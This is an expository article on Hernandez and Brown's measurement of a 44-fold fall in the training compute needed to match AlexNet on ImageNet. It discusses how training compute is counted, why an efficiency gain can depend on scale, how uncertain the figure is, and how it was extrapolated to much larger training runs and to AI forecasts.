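# Measured algorithmic efficiency in ImageNet classification and the training budgets it was measured at

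## ImageNet, training compute and what an efficiency gain means

In machine learning, a training method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency improves when researchers find better network designs or better ways of training them. These gains don't depend on hardware, because a more efficient method needs fewer arithmetic operations on any chip. One of the best-known measurements of algorithmic efficiency concerns image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012.

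The training runs behind that number were small. If a new method needs 44 times less computation than an old one at a small budget, the saving at a budget a thousand times larger could be the same, several times greater, or nearly gone. Explaining why requires knowing what the researchers measured, how they counted computation, and what a "gain" means when it can vary with the size of the run.

### ImageNet-1k and AlexNet

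ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In 2014 it had about 14.2 million, in nearly 22,000 categories. Most research on image classification uses a subset, ImageNet-1k, which comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the subset. They gathered photographs from Flickr and image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. From 2012 the subset had 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test.

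Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so "apple" would be a reasonable answer. The organisers therefore let a program name five categories per image and accepted the answer if the label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the program's answer is accepted under this rule. Top-1 accuracy is the share for which the program's first guess matches the label. The error rate is the remainder, so a top-5 accuracy of 80% is a top-5 error of 20%.

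In 2012 a convolutional network won the competition, that is, a network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that it had eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters, and that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a consumer model with 3 GB of memory. In that time the network went through the training set about 90 times; one such pass is an epoch. The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. (The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network of the kind now called AlexNet had an error of 18.2%.)

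Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet as their reference point because it set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and because researchers were still using ImageNet years later, which provided a long series of networks to compare with it. Their target accuracy was 79.1% top-5, the score of a modern re-implementation of AlexNet. The original scored slightly higher, at 81.8%, partly because Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop.

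AlexNet-level accuracy was an easy target by the end of the decade. It means a top-5 error about nine times as high as the winning error of 2.25% reached by 2017. The organisers then retired the classification track (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a network whose structure is public, the count is a product:

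training compute = operations per image × 3 × images per epoch × epochs

"Operations per image" refers to the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into a prediction. The figure is multiplied by three because training also needs a backward pass, which uses the error to work out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that, in each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculations. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about three times as many as the forward pass alone. The first layer needs slightly fewer because it has no preceding layer and can skip the second calculation.

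OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, had already estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplies 0.75 billion multiply-add steps per image by 2 (a multiplication and an addition are two operations), by 3 (to cover the forward and backward passes), by 1.2 million images and by 90 epochs, for a total of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The second estimate, based on the hardware, is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, from two cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second each, running for five and a half days at a third of that peak. The two estimates are closer than the method guarantees, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. For one of the deepest ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015, the first method gives about 10^19 FLOP, some twenty times AlexNet's budget.

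The factor of 2 regularly causes confusion. Epoch AI warns that some software tools count a multiply-add as one operation, which halves every total. Hernandez and Brown count AlexNet this way. Their 0.77 billion operations per image, multiplied by 90 epochs of 1.28 million images and the factor of three, give 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The literature therefore contains two budgets for the same network, one nearly double the other. An efficiency gain is a ratio between two runs, so the factor cancels if both counts follow the same convention. It matters only when someone places a run on an absolute scale.

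Under this rule, a new method can save compute by using a network that needs fewer operations per image, or by learning faster and so needing fewer epochs. The rule doesn't count compute used before the final run, such as in failed attempts and the search for good settings.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Such a saving is called a compute-equivalent gain, a term from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To measure improvements as different as better prompts and access to a web browser in a common unit, they asked how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. If a technique helps as much as training with five times the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

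A single number is enough to describe an efficiency gain if the gain is the same at every training budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop that assumption and define the gain as a function of the budget. If the new method needs only a smaller budget C′ to perform as well as the old method does with a budget C, the gain at C is f(C) = C/C′. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of compute: the network's design, the training recipe, and the way the budget is split between a larger network and more data.

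Whether f varies with C depends on how quickly each method's error falls as its budget grows. In experiments, error often follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If both methods follow one, the old method's error is a·C^(−p) and the new method's is b·C^(−q), where a and b set the height of the two curves and p and q set how steeply they fall. Ten times the compute removes about 17% of the error if the exponent is 0.08 and about 21% if it is 0.10.

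The two methods perform equally well when their errors are equal:

b·C′^(−q) = a·C^(−p)

Solving for the new method's budget gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/q) · C^(p/q)

and dividing C by this gives the gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

Only the second factor contains the budget. If the exponents are equal, 1 − p/q is zero, so the factor is 1 and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every budget. If the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent. When q is greater than p, the new method's error falls more steeply and the gain grows with the budget. When q is smaller than p, the gain shrinks as the budget grows.

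If p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the exponent on C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A thousandfold larger budget then raises the gain about fourfold, since 1,000^0.2 is about 4. These values are made up, but they are similar in size to the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to two kinds of language model. Small differences between exponents therefore matter over the range of budgets that AI developers use.

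The power 1/q in the formula's first factor magnifies small differences in error. If both exponents are 0.10 and the gain is 44, a/b is only about 1.46, since 1.46 to the tenth power is about 44. At equal budgets, the new method then makes roughly a third fewer errors. The same power magnifies mistakes in estimating the error, so misjudging one method's error by 5% of its value changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 1.6.

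### Three curves through one point

Imagine a graph with the old method's budget along the bottom and the gain up the side, both on logarithmic scales. Each version of f(C) is then a straight line with slope 1 − p/q. A scale-invariant gain is a flat line, a growing gain a rising one, and a shrinking gain a falling one. Now let all three lines pass through the same point, a gain of 44 at some small budget, and follow them to the right:

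| Exponents | Gain at the small budget | At 1,000 times the budget | At 1,000,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.08, q = 0.10 (rising) | 44 | 175 | about 700 |
| p = q (flat) | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.08 (falling) | 44 | 8 | 1.4 |

The falling line eventually reaches a gain of 1, in this example at a little under four million times the starting budget. Beyond that, the old method needs less compute than the new one.

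When an efficiency gain depends on scale, a report of it must also specify which method's budget it refers to. The table uses the old method's budget. If we instead fix the new method's budget and calculate how much more the old method would need, the line has slope q/p − 1. For p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, that slope is 0.25, so a thousandfold increase in the new method's budget multiplies the gain by 5.6, compared with 4 for the same increase in the old method's budget.

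Real error curves eventually flatten, because no amount of compute can remove some mistakes caused by ambiguous photographs or wrong labels. (Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images and found five bad labels.) Researchers usually estimate this error floor, subtract it, and fit the power law to what is left, as Gundlach and colleagues do for their language models. If both methods have the same floor, the formula for f(C) still holds for the error above it. But an old method may level off at a higher error than the new one. Once the new method's error falls below that level, no budget is large enough for the old method to match it, so the gain is undefined.

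This is a real possibility on ImageNet-1k, because the number of training images is fixed. Krizhevsky and colleagues already had to counter overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does worse on new ones, with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million images. A much bigger AlexNet would have been harder to keep from overfitting on the same data. The phrase "the old method at a larger budget" therefore needs a definition. Hernandez and Brown take scaling up an old model to mean more compute, the extra parameters that go with it, enough extra data to prevent overfitting, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." This definition is reasonable, but it describes training runs that hardly anyone has carried out, because few people spend large budgets on outdated networks.

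What researchers can do cheaply is train an old and a new network until each reaches one target accuracy. That yields one pair of budgets and therefore one point on the curve. Hernandez and Brown present their own results in these terms, as points taken from a plot of performance against training compute. A single point fixes the height of the line and leaves its slope open. For the slope one needs a second point, at a higher target accuracy and so at a larger budget:

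1 − p/q = log(f₂/f₁) / log(C₂/C₁)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the gains at the old method's budgets C₁ and C₂. The two budgets must be far apart for the answer to be very useful. Over a tenfold range, a slope of 0.2 changes the gain by a factor of about 1.6, and the 5% misjudgement above could produce a change that large by itself.

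## The 44-fold fall in compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown based their estimate on sixteen networks from 2012 to 2019. They compared how much compute it takes to train each one from scratch to 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-1k.

### How the comparison worked

They trained fifteen of the sixteen networks themselves. Most of the code came from the example models that accompany PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, and the rest from other public re-implementations. For EfficientNet-b0, the newest network, they used its designers' figures.

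Hernandez and Brown left nearly all settings at PyTorch's suggested values. They trained each network on batches of 256 images, with a schedule of 90 epochs. After each batch, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the learning rate determines how large the shift is. The rate started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG, two designs from 2014, and fell a thousandfold over the run. As a check, they trained ResNet-18 with higher and lower starting rates and with larger and smaller total reductions, and the suggested values did best. Their one notable change was to the shape of the schedule, and it affected the results a good deal.

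They then counted each network's compute only up to the epoch at which it first equalled or beat AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50, for example, passed the target after 8 epochs, so its count excludes the remaining 82, which raised its top-5 accuracy to 92.8%. AlexNet's own count covers all 90 epochs, because its final accuracy is the target.

The table gives the result for every network. The last column is AlexNet's compute divided by that network's compute. Operations per image are for the forward pass and count a multiply-add as one operation.

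| Network | Epochs to reach the target | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 | 0.9 |
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3.43 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7 | 4.29 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 | 2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 2.70 | 3.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 53 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
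| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| MobileNet v2 | 16 | 0.33 | 13 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | 13 | 0.31 | 17 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Five of these networks each reached the target with less compute than any earlier network in the comparison. They were GoogLeNet (September 2014), MobileNet (April 2017), ShuffleNet (July 2017), ShuffleNet v2 (June 2018) and EfficientNet (May 2019), with dates taken from OpenAI's post on the result. Hernandez and Brown summarise the trend as the required compute halving every 16 months. They estimate that Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

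After GoogLeNet, no new record came for 31 months, and then two came in under three months. Some of the best-known advances in the field appeared during that gap, including batch normalisation and the ResNets, both from 2015.

A network can reduce training compute by needing fewer epochs or fewer operations per image, and the record holders differed in how much they gained from each. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more operations per image, for a net gain of 4.3-fold. ShuffleNet v2 cut operations per image 5.5-fold and epochs 4.5-fold. EfficientNet-b0 gained mainly from needing fewer epochs. It reached the target in 4, about 22 times fewer than AlexNet, while using half as many operations per image as AlexNet and almost three times as many as ShuffleNet v2.

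### Accurate networks that scored badly

Several networks in the upper half of the table had much higher final accuracy than AlexNet. VGG-11 finished at 86.8% top-5 in Hernandez and Brown's run, against AlexNet's 79%, yet it needed 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach the target. When they plotted accuracy against compute throughout training, VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach. Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, also needed more compute than AlexNet. ResNet-50 reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.2.

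Network size explains much of this. A bigger network learns more from each pass through the data, but each pass takes more compute. Among the ResNets, going from 18 layers to 50 cuts the epochs needed from 15 to 8 but more than doubles the operations per image, so the larger network needs slightly more compute overall. The extra capacity helps at accuracies well above 79.1%, which this measurement doesn't cover. A network can also be too small. SqueezeNet uses fewer operations per image than EfficientNet-b0, but it takes 53 epochs to reach the target and ends training barely above it, at 80.6%.

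To see how much size alone mattered, Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, reducing its depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its input resolution by 1.3. This made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, without any new design ideas. Combined with the full-sized network's 2.2-fold gain over AlexNet, the total gain was about 4.7-fold, slightly better than GoogLeNet's. Operations per image are proportional to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so the shrinking must have cut them by a factor of three or more. Total compute only halved, so the smaller network evidently needed more epochs.

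Hernandez and Brown consider AlexNet optimally sized for its own accuracy, so it had no such handicap. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) found independent evidence for this in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They trained a close relative of AlexNet on smaller images to save time and changed one feature at a time. Halving the number of filters in each layer lowered top-1 accuracy by 5.5 points. Widening the network raised accuracy, but the gains soon levelled off. They concluded that the original width was close to the best for the compute.

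Small networks set every record after GoogLeNet, and three of the four designs were made for phones. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of networks for "mobile and embedded vision applications". *ShuffleNet* (2017) mentions mobile devices in its subtitle, and ShuffleNet v2 is its successor. EfficientNet-b0 is a partial exception, since Tan and Le (2019) call it "mobile-size" in *EfficientNet* but had no particular device in mind. They found it with an automated search that rewarded accuracy and penalised operations per image, with a target of 400 million operations.

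These designers all wanted a network that could classify a photograph with few operations, not one that took less compute to train. But training compute rises in proportion to the number of operations per photograph, so reducing that number also reduces training compute, provided the network doesn't need many more epochs. Researchers who used extra operations to raise accuracy therefore contributed to the 44-fold fall only when someone else built their ideas into a smaller network.

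### What produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown attribute the fall in compute to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and appropriate scaling. They say they ran only some ablations (experiments that remove one feature to measure its contribution) and relied mainly on less direct evidence. Part of that evidence is what each network's designers said about it, and designers have a motive to stress what is new.

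Sparsity means leaving out connections. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every filter reads all the channels from the previous layer, where a channel is the output of one filter. *ShuffleNet* divides the channels into groups and lets each filter read only one group, which saves most of the operations. Stacking such layers would stop information from passing between groups, so the network shuffles the channels between layers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, the 2014 paper that introduced GoogLeNet, presents the design as an approximation to a sparse network. It also describes using filters one pixel wide, which take little compute, to reduce the number of channels read by the wider filters, which take more.

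Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with a factor of at least 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, because GoogLeNet gained 4.3-fold and its designers named sparsity as their inspiration. That leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalisation and residual connections together. This attribution is hard to accept as it stands. Leaving out connections saves operations, but GoogLeNet used more operations per image than AlexNet, and its whole gain came from learning in fewer epochs. Sparsity may have helped indirectly by making a deeper network feasible. Still, 4.3-fold is the gain of a complete network with its training recipe, and nobody in this comparison isolated sparsity's contribution.

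Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to each layer to have an average of zero and a standard variance across a batch of images. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold cut in training from it, reported in Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015). The experiment used a descendant of GoogLeNet, which took 31 million training steps to reach its best top-1 accuracy of 72.2%. Adding only batch normalisation cut this to 13.3 million steps, a factor of 2.3. To get down to 2.1 million, Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate fivefold, removed dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting) and made several smaller changes.

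Batch normalisation arguably deserves credit for the higher learning rate as well, because when Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original network the same rate, its parameters grew without limit and training failed. The effect of batch normalisation on accuracy also depends on the network. Mishkin and colleagues found that adding it, with no other change, raised the accuracy of their AlexNet-like network by up to 2.8 points but lowered GoogLeNet's by 1.6 to 2.3 points. Hernandez and Brown tried to measure its role by training a ShuffleNet without it, and the network failed to learn at all. This result shows that the design depends on batch normalisation, but it can't be converted into an efficiency factor.

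The evidence for residual connections is even weaker. These connections add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Hernandez and Brown observe only that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them.

Architecture search is credited with the last step, from 25 to 44, a factor of 1.8. But EfficientNet-b0 was also trained differently. Tan and Le describe a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), automatic distortion of the training images, and random skipping of layers during training. They attribute their gains to better architectures, better scaling and training settings customised for the network. The factor of 1.8 therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the architecture, and it excludes the compute used by the search.

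The evidence for the fifth item, appropriate scaling, is the shrunken ResNet-50, the most direct experiment of the set. Multiplying its factor of 2.1 by the others would overshoot the 44-fold total, because 4.3, 5.8 and 1.8 already multiply to about 45. Hernandez and Brown warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Their list is a reasonable guess at what contributed to the fall, but it gives little indication of how much each item contributed.

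### How firm the number is

The compute count for AlexNet is the part of the measurement most open to question, because AlexNet's accuracy barely improved in its last epochs. Its learning rate dropped tenfold after every 30 epochs. By epoch 62, shortly after the second drop, it had reached 78.8% accuracy, and the remaining 28 epochs added 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown point out that if the original run had stopped at epoch 62, they would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The later networks pass the target early in training, while their accuracy is still climbing fast, so their compute counts don't include a similar period of little improvement.

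The learning-rate schedule matters even more for some networks. With the usual stepwise schedule, many of them passed the target at epoch 31, just after the learning rate first dropped. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

With the smooth learning-rate schedule, ResNet-50 passes the target at epoch 8 and needs 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet. If it passed at epoch 31 instead, it would need 1.7 times as much compute as AlexNet. GoogLeNet also crossed at epoch 8. If it was one of the networks that had previously crossed at epoch 31, its gain without smoothing was about 1.1-fold, and most of the 4.3-fold gain credited to sparsity came from the schedule. The ShuffleNets benefited less, since they crossed at epochs 20 and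 24 even with the smooth schedule. EfficientNet's recipe already lowered the learning rate in small steps.

AlexNet would probably have benefited too. Mishkin and colleagues compared schedules on their AlexNet-like network. The stepwise schedule gave 47.1% top-1 accuracy after 320,000 training steps, and a straight-line decline gave 46.6% after only 160,000. If the full-sized AlexNet behaves the same way, a better schedule would nearly halve its compute and bring the 44-fold gain down to somewhere near 22. (This correction overlaps with the one for epoch 62, since both remove slow progress late in AlexNet's training, so one shouldn't apply them together.)

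The correction, which gives AlexNet the better schedule, makes sense for measuring how much network designs improved. A comparison of the methods of 2012 with those of 2019 should leave it out, because the schedule was part of the 2012 method and learning to set it better is algorithmic progress.

The final data point is coarse and comes from a non-standard run. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target in 4 epochs, and the measurement counts only whole epochs. The gain would have been 35-fold at 5 epochs and 59-fold at 3. The usual recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first 5 epochs, a phase called warm-up, so a standard run would still have been warming up at epoch 4. For this measurement, one of EfficientNet's designers ran the training again with a single epoch of warm-up.

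Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think 44 is more likely too low than too high. One reason is that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's accuracy. The other networks' designers tuned them for the highest final accuracy, and nobody tuned them to reach 79.1% quickly. The smoothing experiment supports this argument as well as the opposite one, because if one simple change could make a network 2 to 4 times more efficient at this target, a determined effort might find more. Some of the re-implementations were also less accurate than the originals, and better versions might have passed the target sooner. ShuffleNet v1 finished at 64.6% top-1, against the 67.6% its designers reported, and MobileNet v2 at 68.5%, against 72.0%.

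The 44-fold figure may also understate the gain because of its baseline. As far as Hernandez and Brown knew, the AlexNet they trained started from better initial parameter values than the original did. If that helped it learn, the original 2012 network was less efficient than their version, and the true gain is larger. They don't estimate by how much. They also mention low-precision arithmetic and better use of graphics cards, but those make each operation faster or cheaper and wouldn't change the number of operations.

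Hernandez and Brown think the method underestimates progress mainly because it starts with AlexNet and so gives no credit for AlexNet itself. Including that credit would require estimating how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. They suggest that new capabilities of this sort may represent a 100-fold gain or more, but no experiment supports a particular number. The correction would also cover progress before and during 2012, so it doesn't affect the comparison between AlexNet and EfficientNet.

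The corrections with a measured size mostly lower the figure, and the arguments for raising it mostly come without one. A range from about 20 to 60 seems fair for this target. That is wide for a gain but fairly narrow for a halving time, which depends on the logarithm of the gain:

halving time = months elapsed / log₂(gain)

A 44-fold gain over the 84 months between the two networks implies a halving time of 15.4 months, close to the published 16. The halving time would be 17 months for a 30-fold gain, 19 for a 22-fold gain, and 14 for a 59-fold gain. Under all of these adjustments, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved roughly every year and a half.

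The 44-fold figure covers only the years up to 2019. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records set by training on ImageNet alone, but the list in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* ends with EfficientNet.

The 44-fold figure applies to only one target, AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the choice of target can change the estimated pace of progress by around a factor of ten. They argue that an easy target makes algorithms look less important because an early network can reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. The same network might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, or might never reach it. By this argument, the 44-fold figure is a low estimate of progress, because AlexNet's accuracy is the easiest target in the series. ResNet-50's small gain fits that view, since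 most of its advantage is at accuracies above 79.1%.

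## How small the measured runs were, and the much larger budgets the figure was applied to

AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and reaching it took little compute even with the methods of 2012. AlexNet's run comes to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP under Hernandez and Brown's counting rule, and EfficientNet-b0's to far less:

4 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.39 billion operations × 3 = 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP

Researchers often give such totals in teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a trillion operations a second. In this unit, AlexNet's run is 3.1 and EfficientNet-b0's is 0.069, as OpenAI's post on the result reports. A column in the paper's appendix is labeled with the same unit but lists 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0. Those numbers are actually in units of 10^15 FLOP, so reading them as labeled makes the budgets 86 times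 too large. The formula printed below the column also omits the factor of three for the backward pass, although the numbers include it. Neither error changes the ratio of 44.

Hernandez and Brown count a multiply-add as one operation, but chip makers count it as two, so we double both totals to estimate how long the runs would take on a chip. That gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 1.2 × 10^16 for EfficientNet-b0. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 33% of that speed, the utilisation OpenAI usually assumed for graphics cards, one H100 would finish AlexNet's run in 27 minutes and EfficientNet-b0's in 37 seconds. Real runs would probably take longer, since networks this small seldom keep such a large chip busy. On the two graphics cards that Krizhevsky and colleagues used in 2012, the same calculation gives about six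 days for AlexNet and a little over three hours for EfficientNet-b0.

AlexNet wasn't a small run for its time. According to OpenAI's survey of training compute, most notable results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards and roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0's four epochs of training in 2019 used less compute than that.

### The distance to larger runs

The same survey covers some larger vision networks. VGG, from 2014, took 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Xception, a later convolutional network, trained for 30 days on 60 graphics cards and took about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It also estimates that the power supplies of data centres already under discussion for 2030 could support single training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

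The table compares these budgets in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. All of them count a multiply-add as two operations.

| Training run | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above AlexNet | Orders of magnitude above EfficientNet-b0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0, up to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.2 × 10^16 | −1.6 | 0 |
| AlexNet | 5.3 × 10^17 | 0 | 1.6 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Xception | 4.5 × 10^20 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
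| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Possible runs in 2030 | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 10.3 to 11.8 | 11.9 to 13.4 |

GPT-4's training budget is nearly 40 million times AlexNet's and well over a billion times EfficientNet-b0's. Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen much smaller runs, the largest of which, VGG-11's, used only about 60 times as much compute as the smallest.

The compute that the measurement leaves out can also be far larger than the compute it counts. OpenAI estimates that one early architecture search, which trained 12,800 small networks, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or some 4,000 times AlexNet's budget. A different search produced EfficientNet-b0, but this one gives an idea of how much "training compute" can exclude when software designs the network.

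### From a 25-fold gain to 7.5 million-fold growth

Hernandez and Brown applied their result from small training runs to the largest ones. In a section they describe as more speculative than the rest of the paper, they combined it with OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They used ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency because EfficientNet appeared only in 2019. Multiplying the two figures, they estimated that the effective compute of the largest runs had grown 7.5-million-fold.

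The calculation has three steps:

1. In 2012 a leading run had AlexNet's budget, C.
2. In 2018 the largest runs had a budget of 300,000 C, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.
3. If the methods of 2012 need 25 times more compute than those of 2018, matching one of these runs with 2012 methods would take 25 × 300,000 C, or 7.5 million C.

The third step requires the gain to be the same at small and large budgets. Hernandez and Brown measured it where the old method had a budget of C and the new one C/25. They applied it where the old method would need 7.5 million C and the new one has 300,000 C. Both budgets are 7.5 million times the measured ones.

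Over such a large difference in budget, even a modest slope in the gain changes the result enormously. The made-up exponents used earlier to illustrate a rising gain were 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new. With those, a 7.5 million-fold larger budget for the new method would raise the gain from 25 to about 1,300, and effective compute would have grown almost 400 million-fold. With the exponents swapped, the gain would shrink to 1.05, and effective compute would have grown little more than physical compute did. The ImageNet measurement gives no reason to prefer a constant gain of 25 to either of these results.

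The multiplication also assumes the gain carries over to other tasks. The largest systems of the period included AlphaZero, a program for board games, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge it's unclear how well image classification represents AI in general.

Even at face value, the 25-fold gain accounts for only a fifth of the 7.5 million-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would account for another factor of 8 over the six years. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from developers spending more and running more chips in parallel.

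### Why the gain might be larger than 25

Hernandez and Brown thought a 25-fold gain was probably an underestimate for the largest runs, partly because of evidence from other tasks. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, matched Seq2Seq, an earlier translation system, with 61 times less compute three years later. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8 times less compute about a year later. A retrained version of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, needed 5 times less compute than the original after two months. To overtake image classification, Go and Dota would need further gains of only 3-fold and 5-fold over five years.

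The translation figure is uncertain. It uses an estimate of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, but OpenAI's survey lists 7.3 × 10^18 by one method and 8.1 × 10^18 by another, which would reduce the gain to 11- or 12-fold. (The larger total may cover five networks, since Seq2Seq's best score came from averaging that many.) The Dota comparison is unequal because the game's publisher kept changing the rules during the original ten months of training, and the retrained system didn't have to adapt to those changes.

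Go is the most relevant of the three for larger budgets, because AlphaGo Zero was at the top of the 300,000-fold trend. An 8-fold gain there means better algorithms could still save a lot of compute at around 10^23 FLOP. But it reflects one research group's work over about a year, on a new system. It also can't provide a second point on the ImageNet curve, since a gain at Go doesn't show how AlexNet would compare with ShuffleNet at the same budget.

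Hernandez and Brown put more weight on progress that their method can't measure. Besides the compute that AlexNet saved over earlier methods, they consider DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. They suggest that just scaling it up to reach the level of AlphaGo, the first version of DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken at least a thousand times more compute. Nobody would pay for such a run, so the saving doesn't appear in the data.

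Hernandez and Brown extend the argument back to when many of these problems could only be solved by brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Compared with that, the methods that first made a task feasible saved an astronomical amount of compute. They conclude that efficiency at a task may often improve faster before anyone has achieved it than afterwards. Multiplying the earlier estimate of 7.5 million by their suggested 100-fold gain for new capabilities would give 750 million.

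The reasoning is sound within its limits, but it doesn't support the number. The thousandfold figure for DQN is a guess. The comparison with brute force covers the whole history of computing, so it doesn't show how much of the saving occurred between 2012 and 2018.

The argument also implies that old methods fall further behind as the task gets harder, so the gain grows with the budget. If that is right, 25 is too low for the largest runs, and no single multiplier is right for all of them. Hernandez and Brown seem to recognise this. They recommend examining the whole curve of performance against compute where the multiple becomes too large to mean much. They also suggest fitting such curves to estimate the compute needed for runs that are too expensive to carry out.

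### Vision rates in forecasts

Forecasters soon applied the ImageNet rate to budgets far larger than those of 2018. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Under her hypotheses based on neural networks, the median compute requirement with 2020 methods was about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, which is 13 to 20 orders of magnitude above AlexNet's budget. Her main evidence for how quickly better algorithms would lower this requirement was the 16-month halving time.

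Cotra did discount the figure, assuming halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, and capping the total improvement at between two and five orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post looking back at the forecast, quotes her reasons. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers can optimise directly. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed, so progress would have to come indirectly through work on other tasks. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She doesn't mention the size of the training runs in that passage. She says that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the rate in the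 other direction.

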